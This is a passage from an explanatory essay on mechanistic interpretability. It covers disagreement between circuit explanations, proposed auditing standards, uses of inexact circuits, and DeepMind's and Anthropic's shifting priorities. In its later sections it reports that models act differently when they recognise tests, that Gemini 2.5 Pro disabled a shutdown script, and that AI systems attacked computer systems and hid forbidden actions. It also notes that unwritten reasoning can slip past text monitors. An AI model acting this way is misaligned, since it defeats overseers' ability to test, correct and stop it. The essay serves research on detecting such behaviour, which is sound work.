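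The rule spares regulators from deciding which settings are correct. The provider lists the defensible options, cites a source for each, and reports how far the results agree. But agreement does not make a statement true. Random circuits with 1,000 edges would pass perfectly, because they all give the same statement. The 20 per cent tolerance also allows analysts to disagree more than 20 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of combinations give one statement, two randomly chosen analysts will disagree 32 to 36 per cent of the time.

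A competent analyst would also be unlikely to file all of these circuits. The circuits' accuracy rose with size from 51 to 95 per cent, and guessing between two names would be right about half the time. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten edges. If regulators accepted only circuits that can do the task on their own, much of the disagreement might disappear. Mahale's results show that the choice of settings can determine the explanation, but the 73.2 per cent figure may overstate how often careful analysts would disagree.

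The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026. A larger model gives analysts more layers and components to disagree about, but Mahale does not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Mahale calls the measured rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods, such as optimal ablation. This does not follow, because adding a method that produces the most common statement could lower the rate.

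### Standards for auditing

*Explanation Multiplicity* responds to a call from Lan and colleagues for common standards in mechanistic interpretability. In their main example, two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of how a neural network learns group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

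One proposal is a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that do not fit in a paper. Researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would track the evidence behind each claim. If an assumption proved false, the system would notify everyone following the claims that depend on it.

In an invented medical example, researchers say they have found the components a model uses to recognise heart attacks in short patient descriptions. Auditors approve the prompts, confirm that the corrupted versions work as intended, and reproduce the main results on new data. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or shift it in the wrong direction, so the study's conclusion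 is wrong even though its results are reproducible.

Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten requirements. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit met eight, but did not show that the result was stable across random seeds or that the search had explored ties when choosing which parts to remove. The tool checks only whether the text contains evidence for each requirement, so it cannot detect a badly run experiment. The requirements include robustness on new data but not a search for the worst prompts. An explanation could therefore pass even if its circuit sometimes output the giver's name, as the published IOI circuit does.

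One of the ten requirements is a comparison with a null baseline, such as a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains the need for one by analogy with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found apparent responses to human emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

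Critics could object that the field is too young and changes too quickly for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that basic techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, and that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. Their platform does not yet have users, and they say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested it in practice.

### Uses that do not require an exact circuit

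An inexact circuit can still help researchers form hypotheses about the full model. Wang and colleagues used the IOI circuit to predict that repeating the correct name, Mary, in the prompt would cause GPT-2 small to make more errors, then confirmed this on the full model. Because they tested the full model directly, the finding holds even if the circuit is unfaithful on other prompts.

A circuit can also guide an edit. In the medical example, Lan and colleagues suggest that developers could use a circuit to retrain or remove only the relevant components when clinical guidelines change. The developers would then test the whole edited model, so an error in the circuit might waste their time without necessarily making the product unsafe. But the tests would cover only a sample of prompts and could miss rare failures too. Testing would not fully solve the reward-model problem, because training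 could still exploit a gap that the tests missed.

Incomplete knowledge of a model's internals has already changed a safety assessment. Nanda and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal signals, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need a circuit. Researchers who run such experiments must still show that the change in behaviour is not a side effect of the intervention.

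Individual neurons can be useful in a similar way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

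Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A circuit analysis would have taken much more work, and they would still have had to test its conclusion on the model.

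### Where the laboratories stand

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that the DeepMind team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. The team now chooses problems relevant to safety and measures progress by whether a method helps to solve them. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems "far out of reach" to them, partly because self-repair makes it hard to interpret experiments that disable components. They do not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and they do not want it to stop. Two of the co-authors, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, helped to develop and test the circuit methods described in earlier sections.

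Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss problems. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

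*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of Anthropic's newer tools, the natural language autoencoder. One model translates internal signals into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the signals from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model's internal signals represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey argues that the growth in unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to test and improve tools that inspect a model's internal signals.

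Other researchers still hope for more complete explanations. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are an attempt to make whole circuits readable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can already understand most neurons in ordinary models with up to trillions of parameters. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how top models work.

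Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a circuit needs separate evidence. Researchers could know what every neuron in a model responds to and still omit from the circuit a neuron that matters only on rare prompts.
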